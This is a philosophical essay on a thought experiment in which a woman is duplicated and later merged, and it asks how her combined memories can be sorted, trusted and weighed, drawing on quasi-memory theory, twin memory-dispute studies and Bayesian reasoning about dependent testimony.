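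A causal requirement also doesn't prevent two people's actions from joining into one sequence. Suppose M-type chains connect Beth with Alan, and Alan with the person who switched off the lights. Someone who traced Beth's recollection back only as far as Alan would conclude that Alan performed both actions. They would have to trace each action separately to avoid this mistake.

Shoemaker thought that a person who quasi-remembers an action from the inside may presume, without tracing the memory's origin, that she did it unless there is evidence that the causal chain branched. Even if blood transfusions carried memories, she could think that she was more likely to have done it than any other particular person, because her own memories would outnumber those from any one donor. This reasoning helps a patient who has one unexplained memory of repairing a bicycle among thousands of ordinary memories.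 It doesn't help the merged Nora with her memories of the days between Monday and Friday, since the two streams contributed about equally.

### Two lines that meet again

Parfit took a more general condition from Shoemaker's discussion, that quasi-memories can give us knowledge of the world only if the observations they preserve trace fairly continuous paths through space and time. In fact these paths are single and separate, so each person can treat the observations on one of them as their own. Parfit thought that if the paths formed a network that frequently interlocked, we couldn't usefully assign the observations to lasting observers and would need a more complicated way to describe them.

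Nora's history is far simpler than that. Her path divides on Monday, and the two branches meet on Friday. Each branch is as continuous as an ordinary life between those days, so the merged Nora can still group her observations by path. Parfit's people who fuse every autumn and divide every spring would find this much harder, because after ten autumns one of them could have recollections from as many as 1,024 people.

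The order of events is a related difficulty. Campbell (1997), in *The Structure of Time in Autobiographical Memory*, asks whether people must think of time as a line in order to have memories they would report with "I remember I...". On a line, no time is earlier than itself, and two times can't each be earlier than the other. If one time is earlier than a second and the second is earlier than a third, the first is earlier than the third. Of any two different times, one is earlier.

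Calendar dates have this structure, and anyone who understands them can see which of two dates comes first. But people presumably remembered their own lives before anyone invented the calendar, and children still do before they learn to use one. Campbell mentions that the time of autobiographical memory might instead have the structure of a tree, or of a set of separate streams, each of which is a line.

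A person who has followed a single path can naturally put her memories on one line. Anna may not know what year she dropped the jug, but she can remember sweeping up the pieces and then leaving for school. The merged Nora can order events within each of her two streams in the same way. Between Monday and Friday, though, her recollections form two lines that share both ends, and she can't tell from them alone whether the concert came before the swim.

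Wednesday's video call helps the merged Nora order some of her memories because it belongs to both lines. Anything Lisbon Nora did before the call came before anything Oslo Nora did after it. But the concert and the swim both happened after the call, so the merged Nora needs a clock to tell which came first.

### A cello by the harbour

Suppose the merged Nora walks alone beside the harbour in Oslo on Sunday. As she walks, she recalls the cellist at Thursday's concert in Lisbon, where Lisbon Nora sat beside a friend, Inês. When she thinks about the walk in December, she seems to remember strolling along the harbour with Inês while someone played a cello. Each element comes from a real experience, but nobody had the experience she seems to remember.

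On Sunday, her state of mind included both the harbour and the concert, just as Alan's included both the lights and the door. The December memory is more misleading than Beth's because it puts the two things in the same place at the same time. It may also look like any other memory. People recall a scene from one location even when they have put it together from several experiences, so a single point of view doesn't show that the memory came from a single event.

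The events belong on these tracks:

| When | Lisbon Nora | Oslo Nora | Merged Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday night | Sleeps in a hotel room with green curtains | Sleeps in an identical room in the same hotel chain | |
| Wednesday | Insults Oslo Nora on the video call | Hears the insult | |
| Thursday, noon in Lisbon | Listens to a cellist with Inês | Swims alone | |
| Friday | Merges | Merges | Wakes up recalling both streams |
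| Sunday | | | Walks alone by the Oslo harbour and thinks of the cellist |
| December | | | Seems to recall a cello and Inês by the harbour |

The place is the most obvious clue. If the merged Nora can picture the painted ceiling above the cellist, she can recognise the concert hall in Lisbon and stop associating the cello with the harbour. *Objects and Objectivity* (Campbell, 1994) explains how people recognise landmarks like this. A newcomer lost in a town may realise that the building in front of her is the post office, seen from an unfamiliar angle. She notices that its features match those of the building she saw before, closely enough to conclude that they are the same building. She doesn't need to reason this out explicitly, but she is right only if there is just one building.

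The merged Nora may recall lying awake on Monday and looking at the green curtains, but both rooms have green curtains, so she can't use them to tell which room she was in. Campbell notes that we can also identify a thing by following its path without a break, but only if we already know where it was at various times. The merged Nora therefore has to recognise some places before she can reconstruct the paths between them. If she recalls leaving the room with the green curtains and stepping out into a street she knows in Lisbon, she can tell from the street which room it was.

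Place can also mislead her about the walk, which happened in Oslo but after Oslo Nora's stream ended on Friday. A successor who sorted her recollections only by city would attribute the walk to Oslo Nora instead of the merged Nora.

Companions can help to tell apart events in the same city. Inês was in Lisbon on Thursday and can say whether she heard a cellist. If she has never been to Oslo, she wasn't at the harbour on Sunday. Friends Nora knew before Monday are less useful when a recollection includes only their faces or voices, because both women knew them and might have phoned any of them that week.

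A date can settle the order of remembered events even when it doesn't identify the stream. The concert programme is dated Thursday and the harbour photographs are dated Sunday, so the cello came first. The Sunday date also shows that the merged Nora took the walk, because by then there was only one woman. A Thursday date leaves two possible streams. Remembered clock times can mislead her, since noon in Lisbon is one o'clock in Oslo. If the merged Nora recalls the clock showing twelve at the concert and one at the pool, she may think these moments were an hour apart when they were simultaneous. People also find the date less useful for picking out a remembered event than who was there, what happened, and what came before and after it.

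The best evidence would be a record of what caused the recollection. The machine might have a log showing that the recollection of the cellist came from Lisbon Nora. But the log would stop on Friday, so it couldn't show what happened to that recollection on Sunday. For that, the merged Nora would need something like a diary entry saying she had walked alone and thought about the concert. Software can record such steps automatically, but people usually have no record of when they thought about something. With both the log and the diary, she could trace the harbour back to Sunday's walk, and the cello through Sunday's recollection to Thursday's concert.

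She has also partly lost a check that other people can use. An ordinary person who seems to remember both a concert in Lisbon and a swim in Oslo at noon on Thursday knows that at least one recollection is wrong. The merged Nora can accept both, because one could come from each woman. But each woman could be in only one place at a time. If Nora also seems to remember being in a dentist's chair at noon that day, at least one of the three recollections must be wrong, misdated or not her own.

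### Mistakes in people with only one past

Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for the judgements people make about where their memories came from. Someone might ask herself whether she saw an accident or heard about it, or whether she locked the door or only meant to. On the usual account, people judge by cues such as how much they can see and hear in the memory and how well it fits with what else they know, rather than by a label attached to it.

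Vivid detail doesn't reliably show where a memory came from. Sheen, Kemp and Rubin note in *Disputes over memory ownership* (2006) that people tend to treat vivid imagery as proof that a memory is genuine, although experimenters can quite easily lead them to report images of things that never happened. They also describe research on memories that people can't confidently assign to either dreams or real life. Such memories are rare and usually concern events of moderate importance, and people often try hard to work out whether the events were real or dreamed.

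This research applies quite directly to the cello by the harbour. The merged Nora mistakes something she only thought about on Sunday for something she heard that day, which anybody could do. The research is less useful for deciding whether a recollection comes from Lisbon or Oslo. Plenty of sights and sounds in a recollection may suggest that somebody perceived the event, but both Noras perceived what happened to them.

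A memory conjunction error occurs when someone combines parts of separate experiences and mistakes the combination for something they experienced. In a typical experiment, people study compound words such as "blackmail" and "jailbird". Later, they are more likely to say they studied "blackbird" than a completely new word. So a person can remember the parts correctly and still be wrong about which parts went together. The experiments don't show how often a merged mind would join scenes from two lives, because participants see the words in one sitting, with nothing as distinctive as a city to separate them.

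### Twins who claim the same memory

Sheen and her twin sister both remember having their first kiss at a summer camp when they were 12, with the same boy, though they believe only one of them kissed him. Sheen, Kemp and Rubin studied such disagreements in *Twins dispute memory ownership* (2001). In their first experiment, they interviewed 20 pairs of same-sex twins, 11 identical and 9 non-identical. Each pair sat together and produced memories in response to 45 words, such as "bicycle" and "holiday". The interviews brought up 36 memories that both twins claimed, or that each attributed to the other. The twins discovered 21 of these disagreements during the interview.

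Two 54-year-old identical twins each said that she was the one hurt in a childhood accident, when a wheel came off a roller skate. They agreed that it had happened on an old tennis court and that the uninjured twin had skated home to fetch their mother. Both could give convincing details, so the details didn't settle who had been hurt.

In another study, Sheen and colleagues asked 40 pairs of twins whether they could think of any disputed memories. Twenty-six pairs described a total of 33. The original paper's abstract gives a figure of 20 pairs for the experiment in which twins rated these memories. The twins rated disputed memories as more vivid and emotional than undisputed ones. Siblings and friends also had such disputes, but less often.

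Studies disagree about whether disputed memories are more common among identical twins. Sheen and colleagues found no difference between identical and non-identical twins, but İkier and Tekcan (2003), in *Whose life is it anyway?*, found more disputed memories among identical twins than among non-identical twins or other siblings.

Parents cannot always settle these arguments. Sheen asked six parents of twins to name ten events each, five that had happened to one child and five that had happened to the other. When she later interviewed the twins about the 60 events, they disputed only two. But in ten other cases, the twins agreed with each other but not with their parent. At least one side must have been wrong each time, and there was often no further evidence to show which.

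Sheen and colleagues then analysed 77 disputed memories, 71 of them from twins. The people involved had been between 5 and 22 years old at the time, and on average nearly 10. The memories were mostly about events of moderate importance, perhaps because serious accidents leave scars and other evidence. People tended to claim what made them look good or deserving of sympathy:

| Type of event | Total | Claimed for oneself | Attributed to the other person |
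|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misfortune | 34 | 27 | 4 |
| Wrongdoing | 21 | 3 | 15 |
| Achievement | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The remaining misfortunes and wrongdoings were uncertain or had mixed claims, and six events counted as both types. The pattern suggests that people's wishes can affect which role they remember having. The merged Nora might have the same bias. If she felt more like Oslo Nora, she might more readily accept that she was insulted than that she delivered the insult.

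The studies don't show that one twin quasi-remembers what the other experienced, because no M-type chain links their minds. The twin who is wrong about the roller skates may have seen the accident and heard her sister talk about it, and later come to imagine it from the inside. The merged Nora would have inherited experiences from both women. Her recollections of the two sides of the video call could therefore both be accurate, whereas the twins can't both be right about who was hurt.

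She would also have nobody to check her memories against. Many of the twins didn't know they disagreed until they talked in front of a researcher, and Sheen and colleagues think other people may make similar mistakes without finding out. Two separate Noras could compare their accounts of Wednesday, but after the merger, their successor has to notice any conflict between her own recollections. If one version has replaced the other, she may have no conflict to notice.

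### Memories that felt like someone else's

The merged Nora may not be able to rely on how a recollection feels to tell which stream it came from. Klein and Nichols report that R.B.'s memories of life before his accident did not feel like his own, although other people confirmed the events he recalled, and that memories he formed after the accident felt normal. If he had relied on this feeling, he would have assigned most of his past to another person.

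While the feeling of ownership was returning, R.B. might have it for one memory but not for a connected one. A successor who sorted her recollections by this feeling might assign the first half of a concert to one woman's life and the second half to another's.

Klein and Nichols think that R.B.'s injury disrupted a specialised process that inserts the self into a recollection, whereas Roache doubts that R.B.'s experiences felt like memories at all. Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, replied that the case must be understood in light of current theory and evidence about memory. On either interpretation, R.B.'s case shows that a person's own past can feel foreign. It can't show how another person's past would feel, because all his memories came from one life. It also can't show how a healthy merged mind would work, because he was a single patient with a brain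 injury.

A continuous pattern may have persuaded R.B. that the scenes came from his own life, but that pattern depends on the single path that ordinary people can take for granted. The merged Nora has two such patterns for the days between Monday and Friday, and both lead up to the present. To tell which past a recollection of wet hair and a bowl of soup on Thursday afternoon came from, she would have to ask which pattern it continues. It follows more naturally from the pool than from the concert hall.

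## What authority does an inherited recollection have?

Suppose the merged Nora decides that the soup followed the swim, so her recollection of the soup comes from Oslo. She may still wonder how much that recollection entitles her to claim. A recollection can have authority in two ways. It can entitle a person to report her own past without further evidence, as when someone says "I had soup" without needing a receipt. It can also deserve weight as evidence of what happened.

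The transfusion patient shows that a memory can give someone the standing to say "I" without being good evidence of what happened, and can be good evidence without giving that standing. He hazily remembers having a cake shaped like a train on his sixth birthday. He has the standing to say "I had a train cake", since nobody suspects that the party was another child's, but the memory is weak evidence about the cake. He also has a sharp recollection of fitting a new chain to a bicycle, which came from a donor who worked as a bicycle repairer. This is good evidence of how somebody fitted the chain, but it doesn't give him the standing to say "I fitted it". *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* makes the same distinction. I can infer from a quasi-memory of doing something that somebody did it, but not, from that alone, that it was me.

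The merged Nora could be an excellent witness to the concert without knowing whether she may say "I was there". Conversely, if some argument showed that she was the swimmer, she would have the standing to say how long she swam, but her guess could be far off because Oslo Nora never looked at the clock.

### Why ordinary memory has both

Some philosophers trace the authority of personal memory claims to their immunity to error through misidentification. Any grounds my memory gives me for thinking that someone did something are also grounds for thinking that I did it. Testimony lacks this immunity. If Ben had told Anna that he saw her drop the jug, and later admitted he wasn't sure it was her, she could sensibly ask, "Someone dropped it, but was it me?"

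The same philosophers hold that we can't understand either memory or personal identity without the other. They think it is a mistake to treat a recollection first as evidence that something happened and only then ask whose past it belongs to.

The merged Nora can doubt that she was the concert-goer and still believe that somebody heard a cello. As Morgan argued about Oslo Nora, such a belief rests partly on what she has learned about the machine, so it doesn't have the authority of memory alone. But if she has good reason to think the machine copied accurately, her recollection may be as good a guide to the concert as Lisbon Nora's was.

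### Burge on preserved warrant

Tyler Burge tied memory more closely to the individual in *Memory and Persons* (The Philosophical Review, 2003). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he distinguished three kinds of memory. Experiential memory is of what one did or underwent, from one's own perspective. Substantive content memory is recall of a fact that one need not have witnessed. Purely preservative memory keeps a belief available for later use, along with its warrant, meaning whatever entitles the person to hold it.

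Suppose Nora is adding up her travel expenses. Four hotel nights at 95 euros come to 380, and the flights cost 310, so she claims 690. When she adds the two figures, she relies on the 380 she worked out earlier without multiplying again. Burge held that such reasoning presupposes that one can reuse an earlier step "with unchanged warrant", a phrase Matthen quotes in *Is Memory Preservation?*. If Nora had to work out the hotel bill again each time she used it, she could never finish a calculation that took any time.

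Burge also thought that purely preservative memory must retain a *de se* element, which marks a state as one's own. A dog may remember where a bone is, but it may also remember where *its* bone is. Acting on an intention also requires a *de se* element. If Nora intends to post her claim and Inês posts it for her, Nora hasn't done what she intended. To know whether she has carried out her intention, she must keep track of it as hers. Perception requires her to connect successive views with the standpoint they came from, and reasoning requires her to rely on earlier steps as her own.

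This leads to an objection about explanation, whereas Butler's was about definition. Only a creature whose mind represents the world could have quasi-memories, and on his account such a mind already depends on memories that belong to one individual over time. Quasi-memory therefore can't explain what makes someone the same individual.

His account also creates a difficulty for the merged Nora. If she is not Lisbon Nora, Lisbon Nora's 380 is not a step in her own reasoning, so she may have the right figure in her head and still need to redo the multiplication before she is entitled to use it.

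### Quareers

In *Careers and quareers* (2009), Shoemaker replies to Burge by imagining creatures called the "Parfit people". They are psychologically like us, but at twenty-one each divides like an amoeba, and only one of the two offshoots survives. A career is the history of one person, and a *quareer* is the original person's career followed by the survivor's. So if division ends the original person's career, a quareer contains two people in succession. It still has the same psychological continuity as an ordinary human life.

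Shoemaker held that warrant would survive the division, often through quasi-memories that are not memories. A Parfit woman might work out a hotel bill just before she divides, and the survivor might then recall the answer and add the cost of the flights. It is hard to see why the survivor should have to redo the multiplication, since the figure is no less reliable than it would be if one of us recalled it after a night's sleep.

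Burge's account implies that such creatures are impossible, but Shoemaker argued that nothing Burge said about memory shows this. Shoemaker replaced the de se attitudes Burge required, which belong to a career, with "de se*" attitudes, which belong to a quareer. The survivor can rely on the 380 because it comes from earlier in her quareer. She can also regard an intention from before her birthday as fulfilled when she carries it out.

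Burge could point out that the Parfit people use ordinary memory for twenty-one years before they divide, so their quasi-memories may still depend on it. To answer this, Shoemaker needs de se* attitudes to fill the role of de se attitudes from childhood onwards. That isn't obviously impossible, because in a life without division the career and the quareer cover the same events, so a child's reasoning would go the same way whichever of them her attitudes belonged to.

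Shoemaker also thought he could answer the charge of circularity without quasi-memory. Part of what makes a state an intention is that it tends to lead the same person to act later, and part of what makes someone the same person is that their mental states have effects like this. He proposed a "package deal" that defines mental states and the persistence of persons together, so that neither has to be defined first. But the survivor's right to use the 380 doesn't depend on whether this works, because quasi-memory may preserve warrant even if it can't explain identity.

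### Do quareers work for a merger?

Shoemaker described a quareer as running from one original person to one survivor, but from Monday to Friday two women were living Nora's history. We could treat her history as two quareers, one through Lisbon and one through Oslo, which share everything before Monday and after Friday. Each preserves warrant much as a Parfit person's quareer does. If Lisbon Nora worked out the hotel bill on Thursday, the merged Nora can use the answer on Friday, as she can anything Oslo Nora worked out.

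Shoemaker's reply doesn't directly cover an inference that takes a step from each stream. Suppose Lisbon Nora worked out the hotel bill and Oslo Nora looked up the flights. The two figures belonged to different streams until Friday, but the merged Nora seems entitled to add them, because each figure has its own warrant and a single person does the addition.

The merged Nora has to be more careful with beliefs about "here", just as she does with beliefs about "I". If Lisbon Nora thought "It's pouring here" while Oslo Nora thought "I've come out without a coat", it doesn't follow that anyone got soaked. The Parfit people only need to mark which quareer a thought belongs to, but the merged Nora also needs to know which branch it came from.

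Inherited warrant can also fail soon after the merger. Lisbon Nora had good reason to think the hotel cost 95 euros a night, but Oslo Nora had read an email saying the price had gone up. Once the merged Nora remembers the email, she can't simply rely on the 380-euro total. An ordinary person would probably have taken the email into account before doing the sum.

Matthen doubts that memory preserves warrant intact even in ordinary people. He had believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef of Lumière, a Vancouver restaurant. When a friend told him the restaurant now listed someone else, he came to believe that Feenie *used to be* the chef. He hadn't forgotten anything, but he no longer held the original belief. Matthen concludes that memory preserves a trace, which the mind combines with other information to construct a belief. He agrees with Burge that a person doesn't need the premise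 that her memory is generally reliable, but he thinks she often needs other premises, such as that time has passed.

A defender of Burge could reply that a later thought can keep the content of an earlier one by referring back to it, as a pronoun refers back to a name. But to use an inherited recollection such as "The chemist is across the road", the merged Nora would still need enough information to adjust for the day and also for the city. If Matthen is right, this is an extra burden of a familiar kind, and it would be unfair to dismiss her recollections because their warrant changed in reaching her.

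### Recollection and testimony

Burge compared memory with testimony. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept what is presented to her as true if she can understand it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. For testimony, he argued that words indicate thought, thought indicates a rational source, and we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. He first held that the resulting warrant could be independent of perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later called this a large mistake, because a listener has to hear the words. He still held that she may believe the speaker without first inferring that he is reliable.

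On Burge's view, people may trust both their own memories and other people's word by default. If the merged Nora decided that the Oslo stream was only another person's testimony, that alone would not give her a reason to doubt it.

A report of an event leaves out much of what a witness can recall. If Lisbon Nora had phoned Oslo Nora after the concert and said that the cellist broke a string, Oslo Nora would have learned only that and whatever else Lisbon Nora thought worth mentioning. The merged Nora can recall the crack of the string and the cellist's embarrassed laugh. She may also be able to recall whether the pianist kept playing, even though Lisbon Nora never thought to tell anyone. And she doesn't have to worry that Lisbon Nora was lying or exaggerating to make a better story.

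But Oslo Nora could have asked her caller how good a view she had, and Lisbon Nora could have corrected herself. After the merger there is nobody left to ask. The merger also creates a new risk, because a faulty machine could produce a vivid recollection that doesn't come from anyone's experience. Burge's argument about words and rational sources doesn't help with this, because a recollection is not something a speaker has said. If the merged Nora has reason to suspect the machine, she needs evidence that it works.

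The transfusion patient has a better case for treating a stream as an informant. He knows how often he mislays things and misjudges distances, but he may know nothing about the donor. But even he shouldn't always prefer his own recollections. If he once watched someone fit a bicycle chain and now recalls it differently from the donor, the donor is probably the better guide to fitting one.

The merged Nora has no such reason to call one stream "self" and the other "informant". Both women had the same eyes, education and habits of attention until Monday, and their recollections reached her through the same machine. She might feel more like Lisbon Nora, or wake up in Lisbon Nora's bed, but neither is evidence about what Oslo Nora saw. If she learns that one woman was tired or distracted at some moment, she has a reason to trust that woman's recollection of it less, whichever woman she thinks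 she is.

### Shoemaker's presumption

Shoemaker thought that a person would keep some of her authority to say "I did that" even in a world where M-type causal chains sometimes branch. On his view, she is presumed to have done what she recalls from the inside until there is evidence of branching between the act and the recollection. He also explained that if she knows of an act only by weakly remembering it, she has to rely on the weak remembering even to ask whether the act was hers. She therefore presupposes that part of the case for identity and can check only whether the chain branched.

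For an ordinary person this makes little difference, since she knows from general facts about human beings that her history didn't branch. But the merged Nora has evidence that hers branched on Monday and rejoined on Friday, so the presumption no longer covers the concert or the swim. It still covers Anna's jug and the merged Nora's breakfast on Saturday.

Shoemaker's second idea, the rule that a person's own memories must outnumber those from any other single source, is weaker than it may appear. Suppose the transfusion patient has 10,000 recollections, 4,000 of his own and 1,000 from each of six donors. He satisfies the rule, because his own outnumber any one donor's by four to one. If a recollection gives no clue to its source, he is more likely to have done the act than any particular donor is. But 6,000 of the recollections came from donors, so he probably didn't do it. Shoemaker claimed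 only that the person is more likely to have done the act than any other individual is. The patient could say "probably I" only if his own recollections outnumbered all the donors' combined.

The rule also requires a way of counting recollections. A concert might count as one recollection, or as one for each piece or each moment the listener remembers. The choice hardly matters when a patient has a lifetime of his own memories and a handful from a donor, but when the contributions are close, dividing the same evenings differently could change which stream is larger.

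### Equal forks

Suppose that each Nora formed 500 recollections between Monday and Friday, and that the merged Nora keeps all of them. If one of these contains no clue to its source, the chance that it came from Lisbon is one half. Her 20,000 recollections from before Monday don't make either source more likely, because they belong to both women's histories. Each history contains 20,500 recollections, and neither is secondary to the other.

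Suppose Lisbon Nora had a busier week and formed 600 recollections to Oslo Nora's 400. A recollection from that week is then more likely to have come from Lisbon. But if the larger contribution made Lisbon the main stream, the merged Nora would count as Lisbon Nora because of a lead of 20,600 to 20,400, and a few more quiet evenings in Lisbon would have removed that lead. Shoemaker used the rule only for small tributaries, so he didn't have to accept this result.

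Counting can sometimes show whose past a recollection probably belongs to, but it doesn't show that the recollection is accurate. Suppose Lisbon Nora slept badly all week, so only 70 per cent of her recollections are accurate, compared with 90 per cent of Oslo Nora's. The merged Nora picks a recollection from that week and can't tell where it came from. If each woman supplied half the recollections, her confidence that it is accurate should be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.8. If Lisbon Nora supplied 600 and Oslo Nora 400, it should be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.78. Lisbon Nora's extra recollections make her the more likely source but make the recollection slightly less likely to be accurate.

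## How should contradictory recollections be weighed?

The merged Nora recalls the chair approving the budget on Wednesday, and she also recalls the chair rejecting it. She can't reasonably believe both. But many of her recollections only seem to contradict each other, and she should set those aside before she weighs anything.

### Apparent and real conflicts

Suppose she remembers pouring rain at noon on Thursday and also a cloudless sky at the same time. If the streets or the people in the two scenes show that it was raining in Lisbon and sunny in Oslo, the memories don't conflict. If she weighed them against each other anyway and decided that it had probably drizzled, her belief would be true of neither city.

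She can also recall the insult both as a joke and as a cruel remark without conflict, since one recollection is about what the speaker meant and the other about how it sounded. But if the two women recall different words, at least one of them is wrong, because Lisbon Nora made only one remark.

Assigning the two recollections of the budget to their streams doesn't resolve the contradiction, because both women watched the same chair announce the same decision. The recollections could still both be accurate if the chair approved the travel budget and rejected the equipment budget, or announced one decision and reversed it after Lisbon Nora's connection dropped. But if the merged Nora can rule these out, because there was one budget and one announcement and both women heard all of it, then the recollections really do conflict.

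### Weighing two recollections

Her task is to find the right credence that the chair approved the budget, a credence being a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Let A be the claim that the chair approved it and R the claim that the chair rejected it. Let L be the fact that Lisbon Nora recalls approval, and O the fact that Oslo Nora recalls rejection. P(A | L, O) is the probability of A given both facts. By Bayes' rule,

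P(A | L, O) = P(A) × P(L, O | A) / P(L, O)

P(R | L, O) = P(R) × P(L, O | R) / P(L, O)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(L, O), which is hard to estimate:

P(A | L, O) / P(R | L, O) = [P(A) / P(R)] × [P(L, O | A) / P(L, O | R)]

The left side is the odds that the chair approved the budget, after Nora takes account of both recollections. The first bracket is the prior odds, based on everything else she knows. The second is the probability of this pair of recollections if the chair approved the budget, divided by their probability if the chair rejected it.

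Now suppose the two recollections are independent. Once we know what the chair decided, learning that one woman got it right tells us nothing about whether the other did. We can then multiply their separate probabilities. If Lisbon Nora is right about such matters with probability a, and Oslo Nora with probability b, the rule becomes

odds on approval = prior odds × a/(1 − a) × (1 − b)/b

Suppose Lisbon Nora is right nine times in ten, and Oslo Nora, who joined the call from a noisy café, is right seven times in ten. If approval and rejection were equally likely beforehand, the prior odds are 1, and the odds on approval are then 1 × 9 × 3/7, or 27 to 7, a probability of about 0.79.

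In a thousand hypothetical such calls, the chair approves the budget in 500. Lisbon Nora recalls this correctly in 450, and Oslo Nora wrongly recalls rejection in 135 of those. In the other 500, Lisbon Nora wrongly recalls approval in 50, and Oslo Nora correctly recalls rejection in 35 of those. Lisbon Nora therefore recalls approval while Oslo Nora recalls rejection in 170 calls, and the chair approved the budget in 135 of them.

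Suppose instead that this chair approves only one budget in five. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, the final odds are 27 to 28, and the probability of approval is about 0.49. Lisbon Nora is still the better witness, but the approval she recalls was unlikely to begin with, and these two considerations almost cancel out. If the two women were equally reliable, their recollections would cancel out exactly, and the merged Nora would have the same credence as she had without them.

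Besides independence, the calculation assumes that the question has only two possible answers, so the calculation would need changing if the chair might have postponed the decision. It also assumes that the prior rests on something other than the two recollections, and that each woman is equally reliable whichever way the decision went. This last assumption may not hold for someone who cares about the result. If Lisbon Nora badly wanted the money, she might recall approval 90 per cent of the time when the chair approved a budget, but also 40 per cent of the time when the chair rejected one. Her recollection would then multiply the odds of approval by 2.25 instead of 9, and with even prior odds the probability of approval would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

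To use the difference in reliability, the merged Nora must also know which recollection came from which woman. Suppose she knows how reliable each of them is but can't tell which one recalled approval. Given approval, the two women disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.34, and given rejection, the probability is the same. Their disagreement therefore doesn't change her prior probability of approval.

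### Counting one recollection twice

Independence matters even more when recollections agree. If both women recalled approval, and each was independently right with probability 0.8, each recollection would multiply the odds of approval by 4. Even odds would become 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

By Monday morning, before the machine duplicated her, Nora had a recollection of switching off the heating when she left home on Sunday, and it was 0.8 reliable. Both women inherited it, and the merged Nora now has it from both streams. Her credence that the heating is off should still be 0.8. She should not raise it to 0.94, as she would for the agreement over the budget, because if Lisbon Nora has the recollection and the machine copied faithfully, Oslo Nora is certain to have it too, whether or not the heating is off. The second copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1.

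Counting copies of one recollection as independent evidence produces a larger error with each copy. In Parfit's world, where people fuse every autumn, one ancestor's recollection might reach someone by ten routes. If she counted all ten copies separately, she would put the odds at more than a million to one when they should be 4 to 1.

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* describes the same effect in testimony. If Alice tells you something and then Bob tells you the same thing, Bob's word usually counts for less once you learn that he got it from Alice. A second message also counts for less if you learn that it came from the same person as the first. Hedden thinks this is because the messages have a common cause in both cases, and that whether they came from the same person doesn't matter in itself. If he is right, the merged Nora can avoid double counting without deciding which woman she is.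 Brown and Smith's successor has to watch for double counting too, since two strangers may have read the same newspaper.

Dependence comes in degrees. If there is an even chance that one of two agreeing recollections is a copy of the other, and otherwise they are independent, the odds that they are correct are 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. The merged Nora should also be wary of treating her recollections from after Monday as fully independent. Both women learned the same office jargon before Monday, so if the chair said that the committee would "table" the budget, both might misunderstand the word in the same way. Two strangers would be less likely to share that mistake.

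Copies of an old recollection can also come to differ. Suppose that by Friday the Lisbon copy has Nora switching off the heating, while the Oslo copy has her leaving it on. Both copies come from the same recollection, as it was on Monday morning, rather than from two witnesses who saw different things. At least one copy must therefore have been altered since then, either in the life of the woman who had it or during the merger. The disagreement is evidence of that alteration, but not direct evidence of whether Nora switched off the heating.

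To learn about the heating, the merged Nora has to ask which copy changed and why. If only one changed, for reasons unrelated to the facts, and she has no idea which, her credence that the heating is off should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. If she is 90 per cent sure that the Lisbon copy is the original, it should be 0.74. But a copy may also change because of new evidence. Oslo Nora may have phoned a neighbour, heard that the radiators were warm, and come to remember Sunday differently, in which case the altered copy is probably the better guide.

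Because her two streams share a past, the merged Nora can also check them against each other, which Brown and Smith's successor couldn't do. If she compares 200 recollections from before Monday and finds that the copies differ in six, she has some idea of how often her memories have changed in four days. If photographs and letters support the Lisbon version in five of the six, most of the changes probably happened in Oslo. But matching copies don't show that a recollection is accurate, because both would preserve any mistake Nora had already made.

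### Two earlier belief states

The merged Nora inherits each woman's credences about the budget, the weather and many other things, as well as her recollections. The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization. When a person learns E, her new credence in any claim H should equal her old credence in H given E, which is her old credence that both are true divided by her old credence in E. Suppose that on Monday Nora had a credence of 0.4 that the finance director would miss the call, and a credence of 0.3 that he would miss it and the chair would approve the budget. If she learns that he missed it, her credence in approval should become 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

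This rule needs a single set of old credences. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, uses "predecessor" for the earlier stage of a subject that held her previous beliefs, and points out that conditionalization isn't well defined for a subject with two predecessors. Suppose both Noras started the call with a credence of 0.5 in approval. By Thursday, Lisbon Nora's had risen to 0.9 and Oslo Nora's had fallen to 0.3. We can't say which of these is the merged Nora's old credence.

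Meacham proposes conditionalizing each predecessor's credences on the successor's new evidence and allowing the successor any credence in the range between the results. If one predecessor would end up at 1/3 and the other at 1/2, anything from 1/3 to 1/2 is permissible. More exactly, the successor's credences should be a weighted average of the two resulting sets.

The result for Nora depends on what she learns on Friday. If each woman's recollection counts as new evidence for the other, Lisbon Nora multiplies her odds of 9 to 1 by 3/7, and Oslo Nora multiplies her odds of 3 to 7 by 9. Both arrive at 27 to 7, or a probability of 0.79. The range shrinks to a single number because the two women disagreed only as a result of having different evidence.

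Brown and Smith might disagree even after sharing their evidence. Suppose they had watched the call instead of the two Noras, with the same reliabilities, but Brown started with a credence of 0.5 in approval and Smith with 0.2. After conditionalizing on both recollections, Brown would have a credence of 0.79 and Smith 0.49, and their successor may choose any credence in between.

A more obvious idea is to take the average, which here is 0.64. Meacham sets this aside, partly because it conflicts with what he calls the Learning Principle. According to this principle, a person's present credences about the world should lie within the range that a good rule would give her possible successors. Suppose Nora knows that the machine will duplicate her only if a fair coin lands tails, and that she will wake with the same evidence whichever way it lands. Some philosophers think that on waking she should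 lower her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Meacham finds this strange because she knew in advance what she would experience, so it is hard to see how that experience could justify the change.

A rule that gives a single credence can't meet this condition for everyone in a fusion. Suppose two people with credences of 1/3 and 1/2 know that they are about to fuse. If the rule gives their successor 1/2, the first person can foresee a change that no evidence justifies. If it gives the average, 5/12, both can foresee such a change. If the rule instead permits any credence from 1/3 to 1/2, it permits each person's present credence.

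This satisfies the principle by leaving a lot undecided. The range includes its endpoints, so Brown and Smith's successor could adopt all of Brown's credences and ignore Smith's. And because a mixture uses the same weights for every question, the successor can't give more weight to Brown's opinions about budgets and to Smith's about the weather, even if each man knew more than the other about that subject. It also isn't clear that Smith should be troubled by a foreseeable change. He is about to share a mind with someone who starts from different assumptions, which doesn't happen to Nora when the coin lands.

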